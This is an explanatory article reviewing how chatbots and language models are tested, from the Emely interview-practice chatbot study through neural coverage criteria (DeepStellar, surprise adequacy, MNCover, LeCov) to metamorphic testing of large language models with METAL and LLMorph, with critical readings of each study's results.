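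5. For everything else, a generative dialogue model writes a reply in English.
6. More rules filter the reply, a translation system turns it into Swedish, and a synthetic voice reads it out in the dialect of Scania, in southern Sweden.

The team tested only step 5, the generative dialogue model. NordAxon had started with Blenderbot, an open-source chatbot from Facebook, and trained it further on job interviews that were written for the purpose, taken from YouTube or generated by GPT-3. The model works in English, so the tests were all in English even though the product is for practising Swedish. They couldn't reveal misheard words or bad translations.

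### From expectations to requirements

Borg and colleagues wrote 38 requirements, drawing on blog posts, technical reports and their own experience with chatbots. They dropped one, about the formatting of a help feature, as out of scope. Some of the other 37 are easy to check, such as a limit of 220 characters per reply, but others are much vaguer, such as having "a consistent persona".

The team scored the requirements from 1 to 5 for value to NordAxon, effort and academic novelty. Fourteen had the highest value score. The team designed tests for eight of these and for seven others that added variety, 15 in all. It rejected three of the 14, including the consistent persona, as too much work. Correct grammar and spelling also had the highest value score and needed only moderate effort, but the team designed no tests for them, and the paper doesn't explain why.

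Language teachers might have written a different list of requirements. In a follow-up thesis, *Quality Assurance of Generative Dialogue Models used for Language Practice*, team member Bengtsson (2022) consulted teachers of Swedish for immigrants. They wanted a conversation partner that was coherent, wasn't unfriendly and adjusted its language to the student's level. None of the 37 requirements mentions the student's level.

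The 15 test designs follow five structures:

| Structure | What the test does | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | asks for a fact from earlier in the dialogue | 10 |
| Coherence check | estimates whether a reply fits what came before | 2 |
| Toxicity analysis | scores replies for insults, threats and the like | 1 |
| N-gram counting | counts repeated word sequences within a reply | 1 |
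| Simple check | counts questions repeated word for word in a dialogue | 1 |

### A chatbot in place of the user

Blenderbot played the user in the tests, sending 50 prompts per dialogue and responding to the tested model's replies. At each turn, the test program had a small chance, usually 5%, of replacing Blenderbot's prompt with a handwritten one for a question-and-answer test. The program then analysed the recorded dialogues. With 200 dialogues per model, the tests produced 10,000 replies each from three versions of Emely's model (v02, v03 and v04) and from Blenderbot itself, which served as a benchmark.

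This method requires few resources and places the test questions in an ongoing conversation. But Blenderbot is a poor substitute for a nervous learner of Swedish, and it repeats itself. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports that the phrase "do you have" appeared 110 times in the chatbot's side of 100 conversations, compared with six times in the same amount of human conversation. Some of the repetition in Emely's replies may therefore have been a reaction to repetitive prompts. The handwritten questions also made the dialogue less realistic when they changed the subject, because NordAxon had trained the model to lead an interview.

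Later research suggests that simulated users work better when trained on real users' conversations. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, compared simulated technical support conversations with real ones. Human raters found those generated by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the least realistic. They rated a much smaller model, trained on real support conversations, almost as realistic as actual customers, although a classifier could still tell its conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people. NordAxon's published test framework, *GDM-testing*, lets testers choose the conversation partner, so they could replace Blenderbot with a simulated learner.

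### Testing memory

The memory test gets around the oracle problem by supplying the fact that it later asks about:

1. The program replaces one of Blenderbot's prompts with a fact, such as "I studied at Shiraz University".
2. The dialogue continues for a set number of prompts.
3. The program asks where the user studied.
4. A version of BERT trained to find answers in a text picks out the relevant part of the reply.
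5. The program checks whether this matches the original fact.

For yes-or-no questions, the program compares the reply with a list of phrases that mean "no", and treats anything else as "yes".

The team checked 25 randomly chosen results per model by hand. The test reported 85% of the real failures (its recall), and 97% of the failures it reported were real (its precision). Eleven of the tests that passed should have failed. In some, the model replied to a question about the user by talking about itself. When asked "Where did I use to work?", it replied "I used to work at a fast food restaurant". In others, it dodged the question. It replied to "Am I good at working with people?" with "What do you mean by that?", which the program counted as "yes".

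Each version of Emely's model failed at least one memory test in 173 to 181 of its 200 dialogues, and Blenderbot did so in 199 of its 200. These counts make the models look worse than a failure rate per question would, because a dialogue counts as failed after a single failure. If a model failed half of its memory tests and each dialogue contained four, about 94% of dialogues would fail (1 − 0.5⁴).

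Still, the poor results are unsurprising, because the original Blenderbot models could take in only 128 tokens of history. If each turn is 16 tokens long, that covers only the last eight turns of a 100-turn dialogue. Borg and colleagues concluded that a dialogue model would never meet the memory requirements on its own and would probably need a separate store of knowledge. In the meantime, NordAxon had Emely warn users at the start of an interview that its memory was poor.

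Researchers now use much longer conversations for this kind of test. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 questions, each with its own chat history, which is about 104,000 tokens long on average. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), published memory systems answer 68% to 85% of questions correctly on LongMemEval, a benchmark that also asks about facts from earlier conversations.

### Counting repetition

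The stuttering test looks for repetition within a reply, as in "I have a cat. She is cute. She is cute." It works in three steps:

1. The program splits the reply into overlapping sequences of two to six words.
2. It counts the sequences that occur again immediately.
3. It combines the counts into a score, with a greater penalty for longer sequences.

In the example, "She is cute" is a repeated three-word sequence. The worst reply from v02 was a string of 64 z's. The worst from v04 was "It is always sunny and always sunny". Here "and" separates the repeated words, so the program apparently also counts some repetitions that aren't immediate.

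Stuttering was much rarer in v04 than in v03, but it was no milder when it occurred. The number of dialogues with any stuttering fell from 183 to 20, but the 75th percentile of the scores rose from 0.143 to 0.299. This percentile must leave out scores of zero, since 180 of v04's dialogues scored zero.

The "nagging" test counts how often the model repeats one of its own questions word for word. Like the stuttering test, it doesn't need a trained model to interpret the replies.

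### Toxicity and coherence

The toxicity test was meant to check that the model replies tactfully to users who are upset or abusive, but it measured something narrower because Blenderbot's prompts weren't especially emotional. It scored the replies with Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. Hanu warns in *unbiased-toxic-roberta* that Detoxify is likely to label a comment with a swear word as toxic, whatever its tone or intent. A tactless reply in polite words could go unnoticed.

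Detoxify scores replies from 0 to 1, and the team reported any reply above 0.1 because it considered a missed toxic reply worse than a false alarm. To check this threshold, the paper's six authors each read 50 replies and marked those that didn't feel tactful. Their counts ranged from 0 to 20. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

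The team counted a reply as tactless if at least two people had marked it as such. By this standard, the test had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.28, so about seven in ten reports were false alarms. Both figures depend on the two-vote threshold. Precision would have been the same or higher with a threshold of one vote, and the same or lower with a threshold of three.

The coherence test uses BERT to estimate whether a reply is a natural continuation of the dialogue or unrelated text. The six authors judged 30 excerpts, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.46. Measured against their majority verdicts, the test had a precision of 0.85 but a recall of 0.50, so it missed half of the incoherent replies. A second version, which compared each reply with only the preceding prompt, failed the human check, apparently because a single prompt gives BERT too little text.

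### Which tests told the models apart?

| Test | Count | v02 | v03 | v04 | Blenderbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuttering | dialogues with any, of 200 | 192 | 183 | 20 | 190 |
| Nagging | repeated questions in 200 dialogues | 670 | 1,176 | 1,159 | 617 |
| Coherence | dialogues with a failure, of 200 | 122 | 79 | 71 | 114 |
| Toxicity | reported replies, of 10,000 | 391 | 350 | 398 | 526 |
| Memory | dialogues with a failure, of 200 | 179 | 181 | 173 | 199 |
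| Self-consistency | dialogues with a failure | 182 of 197 | 136 of 196 | 180 of 198 | 161 of 194 |

Borg and colleagues concluded that all six tests could detect meaningful differences between models. The evidence is good for the stuttering, nagging and coherence tests. The toxicity and memory tests distinguish Emely's model from Blenderbot, but the differences between versions of Emely's model are small enough to be due to chance.

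The self-consistency test checks whether the model answers consistently when asked the same question about itself twice, so it works like a metamorphic relation. Version v03 failed in 69% of dialogues, compared with 92% for v02 and 91% for v04. Borg and colleagues attributed this to normal variation, yet they also listed the test among those that can detect differences. If a gap of over 20 percentage points is normal variation, the test is of little use for choosing a model. Repeated runs of the same version would have shown how much the results vary.

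The paper gives no results for the other nine designs, so it's unknown whether the models' scores would differ on them. One was the coherence test that failed the human check. The other eight were harder versions of the memory test. Four varied the wording or context of the fact or the question, and four altered the question with typing mistakes, swapped words, missing words or synonyms. The team withheld these results because every model had already done badly on the basic test. If a model can't recall a fact when the question is clear, its failure on a misspelled question doesn't show how it handles spelling.

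### Pass marks and judges

Borg and colleagues didn't publish the scores a model needed to pass, because NordAxon considered them business-critical. The researchers had found no guidelines for setting such scores, so the developers chose them by experiment and could change them by editing the tests. An outsider can see that v04 had fewer incoherent dialogues than v02, but not whether 71 out of 200 was good enough for NordAxon.

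Ordinary chatbots can have simpler oracles. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi and Micucci, 2026) describes Botium, a tool that compares each reply with a list of acceptable ones. Such a list is practical for a chatbot that books appointments, but not for an interview that can go in any direction, so 13 of the 15 designs for Emely relied on trained models to interpret replies.

A judge that makes mistakes can still rank two versions correctly if it makes them equally often for both, but retraining can make the error rates differ. For example, a new version that avoids answering more questions could score better on the yes-or-no memory tests without remembering any more. Bengtsson also used trained models as judges to find that Emely had become more coherent and friendlier, so those findings could be wrong for the same reason.

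Larger judges haven't removed the problem. When Veyret and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini as a judge, it gave simulated customers, also played by gpt-4o-mini, a higher average coherence score than real customers (4.98 compared with 4.52). Human raters slightly preferred the real customers. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge's agreement with people, measured by a similar kappa, was 0.68 on whether an AI agent had completed a task but 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue.

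In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate each of about 30,000 replies. The raters' average kappa was 0.33, not much higher than the 0.25 for toxicity in the Emely study. A yes-or-no judge's agreement with the most common human rating was 0.93 when all five raters agreed, but 0.755 when they were most divided.

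## 2019 to 2024: coverage criteria are rebuilt for language networks

NordAxon had the weights of Emely's dialogue model but tested only its replies. With a coverage criterion, the team might have learned whether 200 simulated interviews exercised much of the network or kept repeating the same computation. The criteria from 2017 and 2018 suited fixed-size images, so researchers first had to decide what to count when texts vary in length.

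### Recurrent networks as maps of states

Before the transformer, language systems usually used recurrent networks, which store their memory in a list of numbers called the state and update it after each item in a sequence. Tian and colleagues had unrolled one such network into layers, one for each item. In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) object that longer inputs then produce more layers, so the total to be covered changes with the length of the input. Their follow-up, *DeepStellar* (FSE 2019), adds that a layer in an image network has a fixed role, while the tenth layer of an unrolled network handles whichever item comes tenth.

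Their alternative treats each state as a position on a map, and each input as a path across it:

1. Run the training data through the network and record its state after every item.
2. Find the few directions in which the recorded states differ most (a standard technique called principal component analysis), and ignore the rest. A state of 2,048 numbers might shrink to three.
3. Divide each of the k remaining directions into m equal intervals, which gives mᵏ boxes. Every box that contains a training state is an "abstract state".
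4. Record every move from one box to the next, including moves that stay in the same box. These are the "abstract transitions".

Dividing each of three directions into ten intervals gives 1,000 boxes. The training data for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, covered 595 of them and produced 13,643 different transitions.

Let S_M and δ_M be the states and transitions that the training data visited, and S_T and δ_T those that the test suite visits. The two basic criteria are:

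state coverage = |S_T ∩ S_M| / |S_M|

transition coverage = |δ_T ∩ δ_M| / |δ_M|

An example in the DeepStellar paper has four states, s₀ to s₃, and six transitions: s₀→s₁, s₁→s₀, s₁→s₁, s₁→s₂, s₁→s₃ and s₃→s₃. A test that follows the path s₀, s₁, s₂ covers three of the four states (75%) and two of the six transitions (33%). Adding a second test that follows s₀, s₁, s₃ raises state coverage to 100% but transition coverage only to 50%.

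Two of DeepStellar's three other criteria give more weight to states or transitions that were common in training. The third, boundary coverage, counts boxes that training never reached but that lie within a few steps of a box it did reach.

On this view, a good test suite covers most of what the network did in training and goes a little beyond it. DeepCruiser's evidence for this is weak. Du and colleagues took 100 recordings that DeepSpeech transcribed perfectly and made 10,000 variants by changing the volume or speed, adding noise and so on. The variants with more transcription errors tended to share fewer boxes with their originals. But heavier distortion could cause both the errors and the smaller overlap, so this doesn't establish that visiting new boxes is a good way to find errors. They evaluated only state coverage and didn't compare their guided search with an unguided one.

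DeepStellar has better experiments. One corrects a weakness in the DeepGauge study, where adding adversarial images also doubled the size of the suite. Du and colleagues started with 100 recordings and added either 1,100 mildly altered ones or 1,100 adversarial ones. On the map with 1,000 boxes, state coverage rose from 67.9% by nearly the same amount in both cases, to 74.5% with the mild variants and 74.1% with the adversarial ones. Transition coverage separated the two sets a little better, rising from 23.5% to 37.9% with the mild variants and 44.0% with the adversarial ones. On a finer map with six directions, state coverage also separated them, rising from 13.7% to 26.0% and 35.4% respectively.

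In another experiment, they altered images of handwritten digits for six hours and kept the variants that raised coverage. The table shows the results for one recurrent digit classifier, averaged over five runs.

| What guided the search | State coverage | Transition coverage | Misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Transition coverage | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
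| Nothing (random changes) | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| Neuron coverage (DeepTest, unrolled) | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |

Guidance helped a lot here, but its advantage over random changes was much smaller on a second classifier, where state guidance produced 69,777 misclassified images and random changes produced 19,738. Higher coverage didn't reliably go with more failures, so ranking the finished suites by transition coverage would have put them in the wrong order. Random changes reached more transitions than the state-guided search but found far fewer failures, and the search with the highest coverage found only half as many as the search that found the most.

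Neither paper tested a network that reads text. Speech recognisers produce text, but their input is sound, and a tester can make a recording slightly louder just as DeepXplore made a pixel slightly brighter. The method for measuring coverage would work on a recurrent translator, but generating tests would require a way to alter sentences safely. Researchers have continued to build on the idea. *DeepCover* (2024), for example, extracts a state machine from a recurrent network to measure coverage and predict errors.

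### Surprise adequacy moves to text

Shin Yoo, who co-invented surprise adequacy, tried it on text with Seah Kim in 2020. The measure compares activation traces (the neuron outputs for each input), so every trace must have the same length.

Kim and Yoo's first attempt, in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Question Answering*, used BiDAF, a network that finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. One of its layers produces a list of numbers for each word of the paragraph, so a longer paragraph yields more lists. Kim and Yoo averaged these lists into one. They acknowledge that this loses information, but the averages kept some of the meaning. Questions starting with "when", "who" and "how" formed separate groups, while "what" questions were spread widely.

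They also needed a measure that works without classes, since an answer can be any phrase in the paragraph. They used the likelihood-based version of surprise and a new one based on the Mahalanobis distance:

MDSA(x) = √((α − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (α − μ))

Here α is the trace of the new input, μ is the mean of the training traces and C is their covariance matrix. The formula measures how far the trace is from the mean, relative to how much the training traces vary. Suppose two neurons vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with 0.5. A trace that is 1 above the mean on both is half a standard deviation from the mean on the first neuron and two standard deviations on the second, so its surprise is √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.06.

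The network gave exactly the right answer to 45% of the 10,570 test questions. Among the 100 questions with the highest Mahalanobis surprise, it got only 27 right, compared with an average of 44.6 for random sets of 100. A tester who checked those 100 answers would find 73 mistakes instead of about 55. This is a useful gain, though the surprise values of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Kim and Yoo conclude that all six versions of the measure can pick out difficult questions, but one version, which used only a quarter of the layer's output, did no better than chance (44.0 right answers compared with 44.35).

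In *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, Kim and Yoo then studied nine networks on three tasks and replaced the averaging with a different method for each. A text classifier must reduce a whole text to one answer, so they could take a fixed-length trace from inside it, as with images. For named entity recognition, which labels the people, places and so on in a text, they took a separate trace for each entity. For question answering, they joined the traces of the first and last words of the answer.

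Kim and Yoo also found that the traces for each class formed a single cluster in an image classifier, while the traces for one label formed several clusters in a network for recognising entities. ("Multimodal" in their paper's title refers to these multiple peaks, not to combining text with images.) Distance from the mean is misleading when there are several clusters. If the training traces for a label cluster around 0 and 10, their mean is 5, so a new trace at 5 looks familiar even though nothing in training was close to it, while an ordinary trace at 10 looks surprising. Kim and Yoo therefore grouped the training traces into clusters and measured the distance only to the nearest one. They adapted the likelihood-based measure in a similar way, by modelling the traces as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

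The original measures worked well enough for text classification, while the versions with several clusters could do better for labelling entities. Question answering remained difficult, although the first paper had concluded that surprise could work well for it. Later work applied the measure to larger models. *Quality Assurance of A GPT-based Sentiment Analysis System* (2023), for example, used it on a GPT model trained further on Amazon reviews.

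*Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, by Kim, Feldt and Yoo, describes a good test input as one that is "sufficiently, but not overtly, surprising" compared with the training data. The experiments on text test part of this directly by checking whether a network makes more mistakes on surprising inputs. Their research questions don't include surprise coverage, so they don't show whether a suite that spans the whole range of surprise finds more kinds of fault than one that doesn't.

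### Mask Neuron Coverage

Transformers presented another problem, because much of what they do depends on attention between pairs of words. According to Sekhon and colleagues, the earlier white-box criteria couldn't be applied to these layers. Their own criterion from 2022, Mask Neuron Coverage or MNCover, counts two kinds of value:

- Word-level values are the numbers that represent each token after each layer.
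- Attention values are the weights with which each token draws on each other token, in each attention head of each layer.

The number of values is a problem even for BERT, which is small by current standards. BERT produces 768 numbers per token initially and again after each of its 12 layers, so a text of up to 128 tokens has up to 128 × 768 × 13 ≈ 1.3 million word-level values. The paper gives 0.1 million, which is the figure for a single layer. The 12 attention heads in each layer add up to 128 × 128 × 12 × 12 ≈ 2.4 million attention values.

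Sekhon and colleagues apply k-multisection coverage to these values and call the sections bins. With ten bins per value, BERT would have about 36 million. Many of these have little to do with the task, since they record what happens to words like "the". MNCover therefore counts a bin only if a test reaches it at an important word or between an important pair of words:

MNCover = (W + λ · A) / (W_all + λ · A_all)

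W is the number of word-level bins that the tests reach at important words, and A is the number of attention bins they reach between important pairs. W_all and A_all are the total numbers of these bins in the network, and λ sets the weight of attention. Suppose a network has 100 word-level bins and 200 attention bins, and λ is 1. A test reaches 30 word-level bins, 12 of them at important words, and 40 attention bins, 6 of them between important pairs. Ordinary coverage is 70/300, or 23%, and MNCover is 18/300, or 6%.

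The lists of important words and pairs, called masks, come from training. Sekhon and colleagues insert an extra layer, just after the one that turns words into numbers, that can block words and connections between words. They train only this layer to reproduce the network's original predictions while using few connections. The masked networks agreed with the originals on 97.4% to 99.8% of test examples.

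"Important" here means important to the network, not necessarily to the meaning. If a sentiment classifier wrongly ignores the word "but", the mask could drop it too, and tests that vary "but" would then add little coverage, even though a developer would want to keep them.

MNCover assumes that a test is redundant if it reaches no new bins. To check this, Sekhon and colleagues used CheckList to generate test suites for BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, one for sentiment and one for recognising duplicate questions, with 24 kinds of sentence change in all. They added the tests one at a time and discarded any that didn't raise coverage by a set threshold, and they tried ten thresholds. The sentiment suites for BERT shrank by 64% on average. The table shows how the failure rate changed, in percentage points, along with the results for the same method without masks.

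| Model and task | Size reduction | MNCover, best threshold | MNCover, average threshold | No masks, best threshold | No masks, average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 64% | +13.8 | +1.6 | +13.5 | +1.1 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 63% | +7.3 | −1.9 | +6.7 | −1.1 |
| BERT, duplicate questions | 89% | +6.2 | −0.3 | +6.0 | −1.0 |

The paper emphasises the figures for the best threshold, which a tester could identify only by running all the tests first. In one extreme case, BERT's failure rate on changed names rose from 5.1% to 100% at the best threshold but averaged 16.9% across all ten thresholds. The 100% rate probably means only a handful of tests remained after filtering.

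The average changes in failure rate are a better guide, and they are close to zero. Deleting tests at random would also leave the failure rate about the same, so the filter was hardly better than random deletion on average, and slightly worse for two of the three suites. The paper has no random baseline. Sekhon and colleagues describe the filter as "retaining failing tests", but a suite that shrinks by 64% with roughly the same failure rate has lost well over half its failing tests. In one group of 200 tests on duplicate questions, the filter removed all ten that failed. This would be harmless if the lost failures had the same causes as the remaining ones, but Sekhon and colleagues didn't check.

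The masks, the paper's new idea, also made little difference. They improved the average result for BERT and worsened it for RoBERTa, both by less than a percentage point.

In a further experiment, Sekhon and colleagues did include random selection, retraining BERT with extra examples chosen either by MNCover or at random. Accuracy on sentiment rose from 90.22% to 90.41% with MNCover and to 90.45% with random examples. On duplicate questions, it rose from 90.91% to 91.03% with MNCover and to 90.96% with random examples. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

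### LeCov

The networks in the MNCover study give one label per text, so each network computes each internal value once per test. In a large language model, each neuron has 200 outputs for an answer of 200 tokens, so "the output of neuron n on input x" is no longer a single number. A coverage criterion for such a model needs a time index, t, to identify the step of the answer.

*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines nine criteria this way. Four concern attention, three concern neurons and two concern the model's uncertainty. LeCov reuses much of DeepGauge's approach, and Lei Ma, a co-author, had also worked on DeepGauge, DeepCruiser and DeepStellar.

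The attention criteria summarise the output of an attention head, which is a long list of numbers, as a single statistic: its mean, its variance or one of two measures of the shape of its distribution. For the mean, let φₐᵗ(x) be the output of head a at step t on input x. Xie and colleagues divide the range of possible means into k sections and count those that the tests reach, for all heads in the set A:

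KMAC = Σₐ |{i : mean(φₐᵗ(x)) is in section i for some x and t}| / (k · |A|)

This is k-multisection coverage with attention heads in place of neurons, and with "at some step" added.

The simplest neuron criterion counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold h at any step of any answer. A stricter one, frequent hyperactive neuron coverage, requires it to do so at more than r steps of the same answer:

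FHNC = |{n : for some x, φₙᵗ(x) > h at more than r steps t}| / |N|

Suppose a neuron's outputs over a four-token answer are 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and the threshold h is 0.5. The neuron is covered if r is 1, because its output exceeds the threshold twice, but not if r is 2. The remaining neuron criterion counts neurons that are among the most active in their layer at some step.

The uncertainty criteria use only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. One of them is based on entropy, which is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more options. With H(x, t) for the entropy at step t, the criterion is:

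KMEC = |{i : H(x, t) is in section i for some x and t}| / k

A test suite gets a high score if it includes cases where the model puts nearly all the probability on one token, cases where it spreads the probability over many tokens, and most levels in between.

All nine criteria tend to give higher scores to longer answers. Each extra token is another chance for neurons to exceed the threshold and for attention heads to reach a new section, and it can't lower the score. A prompt that produces a long, correct answer could therefore score higher than one that produces a short, false one.

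LeCov is based on the assumptions that a good test suite puts the model into many different internal states, and that this reflects varied subject matter. Xie and colleagues tested the second assumption with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They generated test suites from questions in one, two, three or all of its categories. Coverage nearly always rose with the number of categories, and suite size can't explain this because every suite had 1,000 tests. On the smaller of two versions of Meta's LLaMA 2, for example, the criterion based on the most active neurons rose from 18.8% with one category to 32.1% with all of them. The simplest neuron criterion was already at 90.8% with one category, which left little room to distinguish a narrow suite from a broad one. Plain neuron coverage had the same weakness on images.

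Xie and colleagues examined whether variety helps testers find faults by using it for test prioritisation, which means choosing the tests to run first when there isn't time to judge them all. They ranked prompts by coverage, selected the top 5%, 10% or 15%, and compared the selection with random choice and with three existing methods based on the model's probabilities. The models were LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters and Vicuna, a chatbot built on an earlier LLaMA. A failure was a false answer in the three datasets of factual questions and a toxic continuation of a text in the fourth. Other trained models judged the answers.

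The paper scores each method by its average error, where lower is better, but doesn't explain how it calculates the error. On the toxicity data, the mean absolute error and the mean squared error are identical, which happens only if every individual error is 0 or 1. An error of 0.85 on this data probably means that 85% of the selected prompts produced nothing toxic. The table gives approximate mean absolute errors for random choice and for two of the nine criteria in each case.

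| Model and dataset | Random choice | A criterion that did better | A criterion that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, Natural Questions | 0.63 | 0.52 (skewness of attention) | 0.71 (likelihood) |
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | 0.56 | 0.48 (frequently active neurons) | 0.67 (entropy) |
| Vicuna, toxicity | 0.84 | 0.80 (kurtosis of attention) | 0.95 (frequently active neurons) |

On each dataset, at least one criterion beat random choice, often by a useful margin, and Xie and colleagues conclude that their criteria typically outperform the existing methods. But the best criterion depended on the model and the data. Counting frequently active neurons gave the best results for Vicuna on all three sets of factual questions, yet it was clearly worse than random choice on toxicity. Because nine criteria were compared with four baselines, one of the nine was also more likely to rank first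 by chance. Xie and colleagues recommend starting with the attention and neuron criteria, which is reasonable for factual questions but could mislead someone testing for toxic replies.

The ranking also scores each prompt separately, so two prompts that activate the same 5,000 neurons both get a high score, although the second adds no coverage. The experiment therefore tests whether a prompt with high coverage is more likely to cause a failure. An adequacy criterion must instead show when a whole suite has left part of the model's behaviour untested.

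## 2023 to 2026: metamorphic testing reaches large language models

Most of the systems that software testers had examined by 2022 performed one task. SIT's metamorphic relation was for translators, and DialTest's was for dialogue assistants. A large language model can translate a sentence, judge its sentiment or answer questions about it, depending on the prompt. Testers can therefore try a relation designed for one task on another by rewriting a line of the prompt. The tests still need no access to the model's internals.

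The instructions in the prompt must stay the same when the text under test changes, as in the paraphrase test that Cho and colleagues ran on GPT-4. Otherwise a different answer might result only from the change in instructions.

### METAL

*METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023) is an early framework of this kind. It has 13 ways of changing a text, from swapping letters to replacing words with antonyms, and covers six tasks: sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, news classification, question answering, summarisation and information retrieval. Hyun and colleagues used it to test Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2. They count 273 relations because they treat each combination of change, task and method of making the change as a separate relation, while Cho and colleagues count one for each of the 13 changes.

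For classification, METAL usually requires the same label before and after a change. For free text, it requires the two outputs to be similar enough, with a threshold of 0.6 for question answering and summarisation. Llama 2 failed 99% of the robustness tests on summarisation. Sensitivity to small changes probably doesn't explain all of these failures, since Hyun and colleagues found that Llama 2 often replied with recommendations and manual texts when it didn't understand the input or the prompt.

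METAL could use language models as well as ordinary code to change the texts, and some of the changed texts were unusable. "What's really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" became "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?" To account for this, Hyun and colleagues multiplied each relation's failure rate by a quality score, based mainly on how similar the new text was to the old one. A relation that fails half the time with a quality score of 0.6 gets 0.3. This penalises gibberish, but a fluent sentence with one crucial word changed can still get a high quality score. Nobody checked by hand how many of the failures were real.

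### A catalogue of 191 relations

Cho and colleagues first collected the relations that testers had already proposed. They searched Google Scholar for papers published between 1998, when metamorphic testing was introduced, and June 2024, and got 1,024 results. They kept papers that tested a natural language system and stated their relations explicitly, but excluded those that tested only for bias. After following up references, they had the 44 papers. None was published before 2018, and the most common venues were ICSE, ASE and FSE.

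The 44 papers yielded 191 relations for 24 tasks, including those behind SIT, TransRepair, PatInv and Purity. The relations most often require the output to stay the same, and next most often require it to change.

The size of the catalogue depends partly on how finely its creators divided it. For example, it has separate relations for replacing any word with a synonym, replacing only nouns, and replacing only words in the premise of an inference problem. The number of relations for a task is also a poor guide to how much researchers have studied it. Sentiment analysis has the most, with 32, but 20 of them come from one paper, while the 24 for translation come from 14 papers.

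### Running 36 relations on three models

Cho and colleagues built 36 of the relations into LLMorph. They chose relations that METAL had used, ones that seemed to suit many tasks, and some specific to a single task. For 15 of them, LLMorph changes the input text with ordinary code, for example by adding a random sentence. For the other 21, including paraphrasing, it sends the text to a language model with a few examples of the change.

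The experiment used 1,000 inputs from each of four datasets. They covered question answering, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction, in which the model has to name the relationship between two people or things in a text. If an input had two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, LLMorph changed one, then the other, then both. This produced about 560,000 test groups, each consisting of an original input and its altered version or versions. (The paper's text gives 561,267, but its tables add up to 549,548.)

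The models, all now old, were a November 2023 version of GPT-4, the open model Hermes 2 from January 2024, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from July 2024.

On average, a relation failed in 18% of its test groups. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate, 14%, followed by Llama 3.1 with 18% and Hermes 2 with 21%. Failure rates varied far more between relations than between models, as these examples show.

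| Change to the input | What should happen to the output | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two entities in an asymmetrical relation | the relation reverses | 80% |
| Remove keywords | it changes | 39% |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | the sentiment gets stronger | 21% |
| Insert a word | it stays the same | 17% |
| Change the capitalisation | it stays the same | 10% |
| Swap two entities in a symmetrical relation | it stays the same | 6% |
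| Take two statements that follow from the same premise | the model doesn't call them contradictory | 0%, rounded |

The last relation hardly tests anything, because two of the three inference labels pass, and a model that always answered "neutral" would never fail.

The two relations that swap entities had failure rates of 6% for symmetrical relationships, such as "married to", and 80% for asymmetrical ones, such as parent and child. This is close to the result for a model that ignored the order of the names, which would pass every symmetrical test and fail every asymmetrical one. However, the paper lists exactly 2,165 groups for each of these two relations, although no relationship is both symmetrical and asymmetrical, so LLMorph may have tested some pairs under the wrong rule.

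Cho and colleagues recommend starting with the rules about the asymmetrical swap, the inserted word and capitals, which had high failure rates and few false alarms. The rule about capitals is open to dispute, though, because a sentiment model that gives "GREAT" the same score as "great" isn't obviously wrong.

### What the labels missed

All four datasets had human labels, so Cho and colleagues could compare the relations with ordinary testing. The percentages are approximate shares of all test groups.

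| | Answer to the original input matches the label | Answer to the original input doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation fails | 11% | 10% |

According to the paper's introduction, metamorphic testing identifies "11% of failures missed by traditional testing". The table shows that this is 11% of all test groups, not of the failures. In these groups the model answered the original correctly but then broke the relation, so the mistake was probably in its answer to the altered version.

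The comparison slightly understates how many mistakes labels can catch, because Cho and colleagues applied them only to the original inputs. When a change shouldn't affect the answer, a tester can reuse the original label for the altered input, as DialTest does, and would catch many of the same mistakes.

The relations also miss many wrong answers. According to the labels, about 37% of the answers to the original inputs were wrong, but the relations were violated in only about a quarter of those cases. A model that gets the original wrong often gets the altered version wrong in the same way. Some of the 37% were correct, however. In relation extraction, 87% of answers didn't match the label, largely because Cho and colleagues kept one label per input when several could be correct. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity".

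### How many reports were real

Three of the researchers inspected a sample of violations by hand to find out how many were real faults. They took up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation. The paper's introduction gives the total as 937, but its results section gives 967.

The introduction also reports an "average true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", which leaves it unclear whether 60% of the reports were right or wrong. According to the results section, 62% were true positives, meaning real faults, so 38% were false alarms. Terragni gives the same figure.

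The 62% is an average that weights every combination about equally. Someone who ran all 36 relations would get far more reports from those that fail often, so the share of real faults among all the reports could be higher or lower than 62%. In their description of LLMorph, Cho and colleagues put the share of false alarms at 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The inspectors could also reject a violation because the relation made no sense for that input, but they did so only once. They seem to have largely accepted the relations without question, including the one about capitals, so a stricter reader might have found more false alarms.

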